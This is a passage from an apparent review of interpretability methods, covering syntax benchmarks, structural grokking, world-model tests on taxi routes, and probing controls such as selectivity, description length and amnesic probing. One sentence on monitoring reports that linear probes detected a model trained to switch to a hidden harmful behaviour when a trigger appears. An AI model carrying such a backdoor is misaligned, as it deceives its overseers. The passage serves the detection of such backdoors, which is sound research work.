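Tests of grammar are a more direct way to check what models have learned from real text. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained five types of model on four samples of news text, with about 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens. They tested the 20 combinations on 34 sets of sentences, most with 20 to 30 items.

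One set uses sentences such as "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". A reader at first takes "kicked" as the main verb, so "found" is surprising. It should be less surprising if the sentence has the unambiguous "forgotten" instead of "kicked", or begins "The child who was kicked". Replacing "kicked" should also reduce the surprise less when "who was" is present, because those words already remove the ambiguity. A model passes the item only if its probabilities satisfy all three conditions. Across the 34 sets, guessing gives a score of about 25%.

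Perplexity did not reliably rank the models on syntax. The most striking case is the recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which learns to predict a sentence's syntactic structure along with its words. Its perplexity was worse on every corpus than that of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word without explicit structure. On the largest corpus, the RNNG's perplexity was 69.6 and the LSTM's was 57.1. Yet on average the RNNG did better on syntax than the LSTM, and it matched a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as many tokens.

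Large differences in perplexity were more informative. GPT-2, a transformer, had a perplexity of 530 when trained on the smallest corpus and 32 when trained on the largest, and produced both the worst and the best results among the neural models. The dissociation appeared among models with closer perplexities. Hu and colleagues caution that scores from different corpus sizes are not strictly comparable, because the vocabulary grew with the corpus for every model except GPT-2.

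GPT-2 also benefited from its tokenizer, which its developers had built from a much larger body of text. In preliminary tests, Hu and colleagues replaced this tokenizer's word pieces with whole words. Perplexity remained good, but the syntax score fell sharply. So the way a model divides text can affect its grammar in ways that its perplexity doesn't clearly show. GPT-2's advantage over the other models was also not entirely due to its network design.

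These tests would probably separate today's large models poorly. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, already scored near the maximum on five of the sets and did equally well when Hu and colleagues inserted irrelevant phrases into them. Their results show that perplexity could hide syntactic differences in small models, but they do not measure how large such differences are in today's models.

### Sentence structure learned after accuracy is flat

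A model can also switch rules during training without a visible change in accuracy. This is possible in the question-forming task that Zhao and colleagues used, because the training examples fit both the grammatical rule and the word-order rule. The rules give different results for "The dog that has barked can swim". The grammatical rule moves "can", the main clause's auxiliary, to the front, while the word-order rule moves the first auxiliary, "has", and produces "Has the dog that barked can swim?"

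In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on 100,000 such ambiguous examples and tested them on 10,000 sentences where the rules disagree. They trained ten seeds at each of five depths, from 2 to 10 layers, for 300,000 steps. Two further tasks were inflecting verbs correctly and closing nested brackets.

Accuracy on sentences like those in training levelled off early, while accuracy on the new structures kept improving. When a researcher would normally have stopped training, models of the best depth averaged under 40% on new questions and under 50% on verb inflection. By the end of training, they averaged roughly 90% and 80%. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) distinguishes it from the original kind, in which a model first memorises its examples. In structural grokking,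 the early model already has a rule that applies to new sentences, but it is the wrong rule.

The delay helps explain an earlier, more pessimistic result. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) found that transformers had the best accuracy on familiar sentences but strongly preferred word-order rules on new ones. Murty and colleagues attribute that failure largely to early stopping. Because ordinary test accuracy had plateaued, researchers drew a conclusion about the design of transformers that longer training overturned.

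Even with longer training, very shallow and very deep transformers rarely exceeded 80% on the new structures, while most training runs at intermediate depths did. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each model's internal computation resembled a tree. The depth that generalised best had the most tree-like computation, but all the models, including those that failed, developed trees close to the correct syntax. Traces of sentence structure inside a model therefore did not show that the model would use it to answer.

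Murty and colleagues trained their models from scratch on small artificial English datasets. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) gives a reason for training from scratch: a model already trained on a lot of natural language may have acquired a preference for structural rules from it. A pre-trained model might therefore adopt the correct rule much sooner, so the delay in these experiments is weak evidence of how long it would take.

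### Valid turns and an internal map

High accuracy can be especially misleading when a test has many acceptable answers. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes an invalid move only when it picks a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, more than 99% of its moves are valid.

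Their main experiment used routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and the turns between them. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and another from 91 million random walks. All three had to predict the next turn without seeing a map.

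After rounding, each model's most likely turn was valid 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the map if, after every possible route, it gives a positive probability to all the valid continuations and to no others. But as the disc game illustrates, a model can nearly meet this condition without having learned anything about the map. The 100% figure is even weaker evidence because it covers only the most likely turn.

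They therefore tested longer continuations. For their compression score, they took two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. A continuation counted as accepted if the model gave each turn a probability above 0.01. For their distinction score, they took routes that lead to different situations and checked whether the model distinguished them. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

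The random-walk model scored 1.00 on distinction recall but 0.50 on compression. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from 6,400 of its routes and found streets with impossible directions. When they instead added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent and that its mistakes were not isolated errors.

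Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this conclusion after examining the model's internal states. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the model's current position from those states with at least 90% accuracy. They also replaced the encoded position with that of another intersection beside the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the model then produced the correct turn from the new position in more than half the trials. Inserting randomly chosen positions instead rarely had this effect, so the model was using the encoded position.

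Beckmann and colleagues made the same measurements on the models trained on shortest routes and got very different results. The first three columns of scores come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection predicted from internal state |
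|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

These models have the same accuracy but clearly different internal maps. How poor the weaker maps seem depends on how they are read. In the shortest-route models, a linear probe by Vafa and colleagues identified the current intersection with 91% to 92% accuracy. The random-walk model was also trained on far more routes, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the data's variety from the effect of its quantity.

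The weaker maps made the models worse at handling detours. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with the valid turn to which it gave the lowest probability. When they replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of turns.

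Beckmann and colleagues trace the random-walk model's remaining errors to how it tracks its position. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. On long journeys far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a different intersection can become stronger. The model then chooses a turn that is valid somewhere else. These errors are systematic, which would explain why random errors did not produce an equally distorted map.

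The compression score was also misleading here. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and in every pair the model had encoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the routes, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The score had mostly measured how difficult the continuation was. Strengthening the correct position signal during the test raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and the share of journeys without an invalid turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

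Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on compression. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle in their test but scored 0.21 on compression, and the highest compression score among eight models was 0.53. These models are now old, and the taxi results are a reason to interpret the low scores cautiously. The scores show that the models behaved inconsistently, but not which part of the internal process failed.

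### Adapting a model to a new task

In later work, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model uses what it has learned when it has to adapt to a new task. They fine-tune the model repeatedly on small datasets whose answers depend only on the underlying state, such as the position on a game board, and then compare its predictions for new inputs. When the answers are yes or no, the test has two scores:

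respecting state = probability of equal predictions for two inputs in the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of equal predictions for two inputs in different states

A model that always answers yes gets a perfect score for respecting state and zero for distinguishing it, so researchers need both.

The main example was a transformer that accurately predicted planetary orbits, even in solar systems it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which should be easy for a model that had learned Newton's laws, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for an equation that described these predictions, they found nonsensical laws of gravity that differed from one set of solar systems to another. The model had learned to predict orbits without learning a law it could readily apply to forces.

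On Othello and a simpler task with positions on a lattice, the models tended to group different states together when they allowed the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the random-walk taxi model, which had similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns. That model also had an accurate map, and the grouping made confusion between intersections less harmful. A tendency to group states by legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent the states themselves. The fine-tuning test is better evidence about whether the model can apply its knowledge to a new task with little data.

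### Two networks that draw the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs agree on every input, not just on a sample of test questions. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a complete picture shows the network's output for every input. One network, which draws a skull, came from an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues trained another by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull.

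Every neuron also has a value at each pixel, so researchers can display its activity as a picture. These pictures showed that the two networks built the same image in very different ways. In the evolved network, the parts were comparatively unified and separate. The trained network had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that changing one feature also changes others that should be independent. Varying individual weights changed the image in more meaningful ways in the evolved network than in the trained one.

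The comparison shows that very differently organised networks can produce identical output. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the networks are tiny and each draws a single picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that fracture limits generalisation and learning in large models. They do not attribute the disorder to gradient descent in general, since other methods that optimise for one fixed goal may also produce it.

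### What earlier training leaves behind

Even small differences in training history can have lasting effects inside networks with matched accuracy. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same parameters, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then received the same sequence of examples covering all ten digits.

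Mutlu counted a pair as matched when both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their scores differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen pairs met this condition within 10,000 updates. To compare their representations, he used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images in their internal states. A value of 1 means that the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. He averaged CKA over two layers and subtracted the result from 1:

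difference = 1 − (CKA of second convolutional layer + CKA of first fully connected layer) / 2

The matched pairs had an average difference of 0.139 and disagreed on 3.06% of predictions, which is a lot for such accurate networks. After 10,000 updates, the average error rates were 1.4% and 1.5%, and the networks disagreed on 2.74% of predictions. If these figures refer to the same images, the networks made mostly different mistakes, because disagreement could not have exceeded 2.9%, the sum of the two error rates.

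More training on the same examples did not remove the difference, which was 0.190 after 50,000 updates in a separate experiment with five pairs. Mutlu also repeated the main experiment with upright and rotated digits, so that both networks had seen all ten labels from the start, and found an average difference of 0.162 at matched accuracy. These are small networks on an easy image task, so neither the 3% nor the size of the representational difference can be assumed to hold for language models.

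### How similar well-trained models become

Some researchers expect such differences to shrink as models improve. Huh and colleagues (2024), for example, argue that large models converge on similar representations. Even Mutlu's networks had similar representations, with an average CKA of about 0.86. When he trained new linear classifiers on their internal states with 500 labelled images per digit, the results differed by only 0.09 percentage points, within the margin he had set for practical equivalence. With 25 images per digit, the gap was about one point, which was not statistically significant. The networks contained nearly the same information about the digits, but it may have been slightly easier to extract from one than from the other.

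Mutlu also cites findings that a path of low-loss solutions often connects separately trained networks. Different parameters are therefore weak evidence that two models work in importantly different ways.

The taxi experiments found more specific similarities between models. Beckmann and colleagues compared the large random-walk model with two much narrower ones, one of which also learned to predict its own next internal state. In all three, they could identify over 99% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and they found an internal compass pointing towards the destination. The layer where position was easiest to read varied between models, from layer 18 to layer 40 of 48. The narrower models made fewer invalid turns even though their maps were no better overall, so models with similar representations did not necessarily use them equally reliably.

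This convergence is compatible with the differences between the taxi models. Random walks include detours and unusual routes, so knowing the whole map helps a model predict them, while a model can predict shortest routes with a much poorer map. Models may converge when they need the same structure to do well on their training data. When a shortcut would work as well, equal scores are weak evidence of that structure. These experiments show that equal loss or accuracy is not enough to establish that models have the same internal structure, but they don't show that equally accurate large language models usually differ in ways that matter.

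## Probe accuracy as evidence of what a model stores and in which layer

When two models get equal scores, researchers often look for differences by training probes on their internal activations. In the taxi experiments, probes showed how precisely each model tracked its position. Researchers set thresholds on probe accuracy too. If a probe identifies a verb's tense 90% of the time, they may conclude that the model represents tense at that layer. This conclusion can be wrong because the probe learned to work out tense itself, or because the model never uses the information. Even if the model eventually uses it, a probe may detect the information long before the model's behaviour changes.

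### Training a probe and reading a layer curve

To probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs labelled sentences through a model whose parameters stay fixed and records the activations for each word at one layer. The probe learns to predict each word's label (noun, verb and so on) from these numbers alone, and the researcher tests it on new sentences. A linear probe has this form:

p(label | h) = softmax(W·h + b)

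Here h is the list of activations, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. A more flexible probe, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), first passes h through one or more hidden layers of its own.

When researchers train a separate probe at each layer, they often take the layers where accuracy rises as the place where the model computes the property. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) reports that Tenney and colleagues (2019) concluded from such measurements that the lower layers of BERT, an early transformer, capture local syntax and the higher layers capture meaning. Similarly, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, and takes this as a sign that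 the model determines truth in its early to middle layers.

The paper also notes that a later fall in such a curve may mean either that the model has lost the information or that it holds the information in a form that a linear probe can't separate. The best layer for extracting the same information also varies between models. For part-of-speech information in English, Starace and colleagues chose layer 3 in RoBERTa and layer 9 in XLM-R, its multilingual counterpart, although both models have 12 layers.

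### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples could learn the tag of each common word and need nothing from the model except the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn this way in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

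They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes pass any reasonable threshold for part-of-speech accuracy, but the large MLP did almost as well on arbitrary tags, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. Dropout, a common way to discourage memorisation by randomly switching off inputs and hidden units during training, did not reliably help, but using far fewer hidden units did.

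Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Researchers still use these checks on newer models, though the controls vary in what they rule out. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports much lower accuracy on control tasks than on all five of its real tasks in Sheared-Llama. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models classified the state of the evidence a model had received, using three labels. They scored 69% to 91%, but only about 33% after the researchers shuffled the labels. This is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's. If the labels are shuffled example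 by example, nothing a probe learns in training helps with new examples, so even one that memorises all its training data will score near chance.

A better control preserves the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful internal states from failed ones in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. For the control, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in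 Qwen, so position alone does not explain their scores.

### Whether a probe should be simple

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, but Pimentel and colleagues (2020) challenged their reasoning with an argument from information theory. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, set out the disagreement by splitting a probe's loss into three parts:

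probe loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty of the labels T. I(T; R), the mutual information, is how much knowing the activations R reduces that uncertainty. KL is the gap between the probe's probabilities and the best probabilities that can be derived from R. A probe can therefore have a low loss because the activations are informative or because the probe has learned the task well, a distinction Hewitt and Liang drew.

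The same equation supports using powerful probes. If KL were zero, the loss would measure the information exactly, and a more flexible probe can bring KL closer to zero. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the structure is absent.

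However, the total amount of information is not very useful for comparing layers. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the labels than the text does. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. An ideal probe could score as well on the first layer as on any later one, so the curve would not show what each layer had contributed. Researchers who draw layer curves usually want to know how easily they can extract a property, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes from the amount of information present. Liu and colleagues' look-up table, which had the lowest possible loss but the worst linear-probe accuracy, illustrates the difference.

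Pimentel and colleagues proposed another control, the control function, which randomises the activations and keeps the real labels. Zhu and Rudzicz prove that this control and Hewitt and Liang's have nearly the same error when used to estimate information, if both use loss instead of accuracy and the randomisation is ideal. Each error is the difference between two KL terms, one for the real task and one for the control.

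Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments support this less strongly than they claim. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' criterion was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and loss versions of the same control agreed no better, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.18. But with correlations this low, the two criteria could easily lead a researcher to choose different probes.

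The proof also assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. This assumption fails in Hewitt and Liang's task, because each word always has the same random label and the activations usually reveal the word.

### Untrained models as a baseline

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, show that this dependence matters in practice. They probed GPT-2 and an untrained copy with randomly reset parameters for parts of speech. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method that learns a prefix for the input and has the model itself produce the label.

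| Model | Method | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| Trained | MLP probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| Trained | Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 |
| Untrained | Linear probe | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |
| Untrained | MLP probe | 47.9% | 45.7% | 2.2 |
| Untrained | Prompting | 13.1% | 7.7% | 5.5 |

Always choosing the most common tag would score 12.6%. The MLP probe scored 47.9% on an untrained network, so that much accuracy is no evidence of what GPT-2 learned in training. An untrained network still retains some information about the input words, and a probe can use it to learn their usual tags.

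The two baselines rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests that it memorises the most, yet it learns almost nothing from the untrained model. Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption that control-task accuracy depends only on the probe. The MLP probe's control-task accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% when they replaced the trained model with the untrained one, so it also depends on the representation.

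Word identity is probably easier to read from some representations than from others, so ELMo's second layer may have higher selectivity either because its part-of-speech information is clearer or because its word identities are harder to read. Selectivity alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring how easily a probe learns

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with description length, which accounts for the effort needed to reach a probe's accuracy as well as the accuracy itself. Suppose two people both have a model's activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A probe shortens the message because a label it predicts confidently and correctly takes few bits to send. But the receiver also needs the probe, and a more complicated probe takes more bits to describe.

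One way to count both costs is to send the labels in batches. The sender transmits the first batch without a probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next batch, and repeat. If there are K equally likely labels and the first batch contains t₁ of them, the total is:

description length = t₁ · log₂ K + Σ (bits for each later batch, using the probe trained on earlier batches)

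In an invented example, 1,000 labels of 16 equally common kinds take 4,000 bits to encode without a probe. A probe on layer A needs 100 examples before the average falls from 4 bits per label to 0.5, for a total of 850 bits. A probe on layer B needs 800 examples to reach 0.5 bits per label, for a total of 3,300 bits. The two probes could finish with the same accuracy, even though the property is much easier to extract from layer A.

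This method also exposes memorisation. On a control task, a probe cannot predict the random tag of a word it has not yet seen, so encoding the tag of each new word takes about as many bits as it would without a probe. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* cites Voita and Titov's warning that accuracy can be similar for real and random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends using simple probes, random-representation baselines, and description length, which weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity. A short description is not evidence that the model uses the property.

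### Properties a model never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find a property that a model's training task never required. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They then probed these models for tense on other sentences, using different verbs to train and test the probes so that memorising verbs would not help.

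The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property had varied in the models' training data. Chance accuracy is 50%. The comparison models were trained on the same number of pairs, drawn from the full dataset. These results are for one type of model, a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal states.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property held constant |
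|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on general text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in models trained on the full dataset. In a separate test with artificial data, models also encoded properties that varied at random, and probes detected them well above chance.

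The result means that a successful probe is poor evidence that a model used the property for the particular answer under study. It does not show that language models store much useless information, because the models tested were small, dated from before transformers became standard, and had a narrow task. A language model predicts text of every kind, so information about tense will help with some of its predictions.

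For monitoring, a probe only has to pick up a reliable signal, whether or not the model itself relies on that signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes linear probes that detected a hidden harmful behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, in a model trained to switch to that behaviour when its input contained a trigger.

### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests use directly by removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. If w is the direction that a linear probe uses for a yes-or-no property, the researcher can remove that direction from the activations h:

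h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) · w

Removing one direction is usually not enough, so Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained a new probe on what remained and removed its direction too, ideally until no linear probe did better than chance. They then ran the model with the altered activations. A sharp drop in performance is evidence that the model used the information, but this evidence is imperfect because the removal may also have damaged other properties. Unchanged performance does not prove that the model ignores the property, since the model may store another copy elsewhere.

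Many researchers remove only the first direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, a single-author preprint on small models, shows why this can mislead. If a model stores the same value twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves the second intact. Jiang trained four-layer networks of five designs on three tasks:

- Parity: saying whether a string so far contains an odd number of 1s.
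- Permutations: tracking the combined effect of a series of reorderings.
- Brackets: counting how many brackets are open.

After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

Repeated removal reversed the conclusion about whether the networks used the information. On parity and permutations, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting all the collected directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The pattern held when Jiang fine-tuned two pre-trained models on parity. Pythia-160M lost 71% and Mamba-130M lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. In most of the runs with pre-trained models the removal was incomplete, so full removal might have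 reduced accuracy further.

In one run, by contrast, a small Mamba network trained on parity still solved the task after the removal, although no linear probe could then read the answer above chance. Linear probes can therefore miss information that a model needs, as well as detect information that it doesn't.

Jiang's layer curves also suggest that the layer with the best probe accuracy may not be the layer where the model uses the property. On the bracket task, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, the last layer (numbering starts at 0), but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points. In Pythia-410M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 22 and the damage peaked at layer 9. This evidence is limited because the comparison used single directions, so it measures how easily each layer's processing is disturbed, and the damage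 varied widely between runs. In the four-layer networks, there was often no single best layer because bracket probes scored exactly 100% at two to four layers in a row.

### Readable before the model can act on it

Probes can also help show when in training a model learns something, but its behaviour may change at a different time. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In Pythia-410M, selectivity for whether the next verb should be singular or plural rose fastest around step 297. Accuracy on the verb-agreement sentences in BLiMP, the grammar test, rose fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A threshold on probe selectivity would therefore put the onset of learning several times earlier than a threshold on BLiMP accuracy, although part of the gap may arise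 because the two measures used different sentences.

The probe eventually reached 93%, but always choosing the more common answer would have scored 66.9%, and a baseline that used only the last word before the verb scored 84.7%. Only the gain of about eight points over that second baseline is clear evidence that the model had information from earlier in the sentence.

A probe can also read information from a model's activations after the model's predictions have come to reflect it less. Early in training, a language model's predictions come to resemble the overall frequencies of words, and later they depend more on context. In Pythia-410M, the resemblance was closest at step 256, but a probe could still read each token's frequency from the activations long afterwards.

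Training may still be shaping how a model represents a property after probe accuracy levels off. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the activations lay along a probe's directions. They compared this share with the share along random directions, then subtracted the same comparison for a control-task probe. The resulting measure peaked more than once during training in about 45% of cases across properties and layers, and it could keep fluctuating after probe accuracy had levelled off. This is evidence that the loss puts pressure on those directions, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

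*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026), a small, single-author preprint from August, is the most cautious attempt to measure whether information can be read from inside a model before it shows in the model's behaviour. The model has 30 million parameters and runs the same block of four layers several times before answering, a design called recurrent depth. It learned to follow chains of relations between invented entities, much like finding a person's mother's employer. Training moved to the next longer chain length once the model scored above 95% on new questions.

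Lam-Muir trained one version on English-like sentences and another on symbols. The English-like version took 13,055 epochs to pass the three-step stage, while the symbol version took 70. The English-like version then passed the four-step stage in 8 epochs, although it had never answered more than 3 of 40 four-step test questions correctly during the three-step stage. We can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it had already been learning something useful for longer chains during that stage.

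Lam-Muir looked for earlier traces of the answers by probing the internal state just before the answer, using only questions the model did not yet answer correctly. There were 40 possible answers.

| | English-like version | Symbolic version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.056 | 0.102 |
| Chance | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Same probe on an untrained model | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| Baseline from answer frequencies | 0.048 | 0.046 |

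On the English-like version, the probe's accuracy of 0.056 is more than twice chance but only 0.8 percentage points above the frequency baseline, which accounts for some answers being more common than others. The probe was never right for 24 of the 40 answers. A test with shuffled labels gave a p-value of 0.013, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but the signal is very weak. The symbolic version gives stronger evidence, with accuracy 5.6 percentage points above both the untrained model and the frequency baseline.

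Lam-Muir concluded that repeating the probe at successive checkpoints could not show whether the signal grew, because the planned design removed each question from the test as soon as the model answered it correctly. Suppose that a probe gets 10% of easy questions right and 2% of hard ones, and that there are equally many of each, so its average is 6%. If the model then learns to answer the easy questions, only the hard ones remain and the average falls to 2%, even if the model still represents the hard questions in the same way.

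A fixed set of questions would avoid this problem. Lam-Muir required at least two questions for each of the 40 answers, all still unanswered across consecutive checkpoints. No set met this requirement for even two checkpoints in a row, because only 54.6% of the eligible questions remained eligible from one checkpoint to the next. Lam-Muir therefore reported that the trend could not be measured and did not collect the activations needed to plot it. To plot the trend, a researcher would have to choose the questions before training starts and keep probing all of them, even after the model learns to answer them.

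## What layer experiments show about the use of depth

A probe can show at which layer a researcher can read a property, but not whether the model benefits from the layers after it. To test that, researchers train models with different numbers of layers, or remove layers from a finished model, and see whether the score changes. If accuracy stays flat, the extra layers may do nothing, but a score can also be flat for other reasons. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed attention layers from several models. On a sentiment test with two possible answers, Llama-2 was at chance from the start, so its score hardly moved, from 49.4% with all 32 attention layers to 49.1% with one, four or eight removed.

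### Depth at an equal parameter count

Adding layers also adds parameters, so a deeper model may do better only because it is larger. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, separated the two effects by making their models narrower as they made them deeper. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They kept the attention part the same size and shrank the feed-forward part. One layer has this many parameters:

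parameters per layer = 2 · d_model · d_ff + 4 · d_model · d_attn

d_model is how many numbers represent each token, d_ff is the width of the feed-forward part and d_attn is the size of the attention part. A hypothetical four-layer model might have a d_model and d_attn of 512 and a d_ff of 2,048. With the same number of parameters and the same d_model and d_attn, an eight-layer model would have a d_ff of 512, and a twelve-layer model would have no feed-forward part left. Petty and colleagues found that perplexity began to worsen once d_ff was smaller than d_model. A flat or falling score at a fixed parameter count may therefore mean that the layers have become too narrow rather than that depth has stopped being useful.

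Researchers built three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and varied the number of layers within each family. They pre-trained each model on about 131 billion tokens. The one-layer models had 1.59, 1.86 and 1.99 times the perplexity of the best model in their family. The best models had 5, 12 and 24 layers, but most of the improvement came from the first few layers.

Petty and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on four tasks that require combining familiar words and structures in new ways. In COGS, a model translates English sentences into logical formulas, and COGS-vf uses a simpler notation for the same formulas. In GeoQuery, the model turns questions about American geography into database queries. In the fourth task, it turns active sentences into passive ones. The team scored the answers by exact match.

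Accuracy levelled off at four to six layers on COGS and at two to four layers on COGS-vf and GeoQuery, whatever the size of the model. The fourth task had no clear plateau. COGS and COGS-vf cover the same linguistic phenomena, so the earlier plateau on COGS-vf probably reflects its simpler notation. If so, the plateaus depend partly on notation and don't establish that six layers are enough to combine words and structures correctly.

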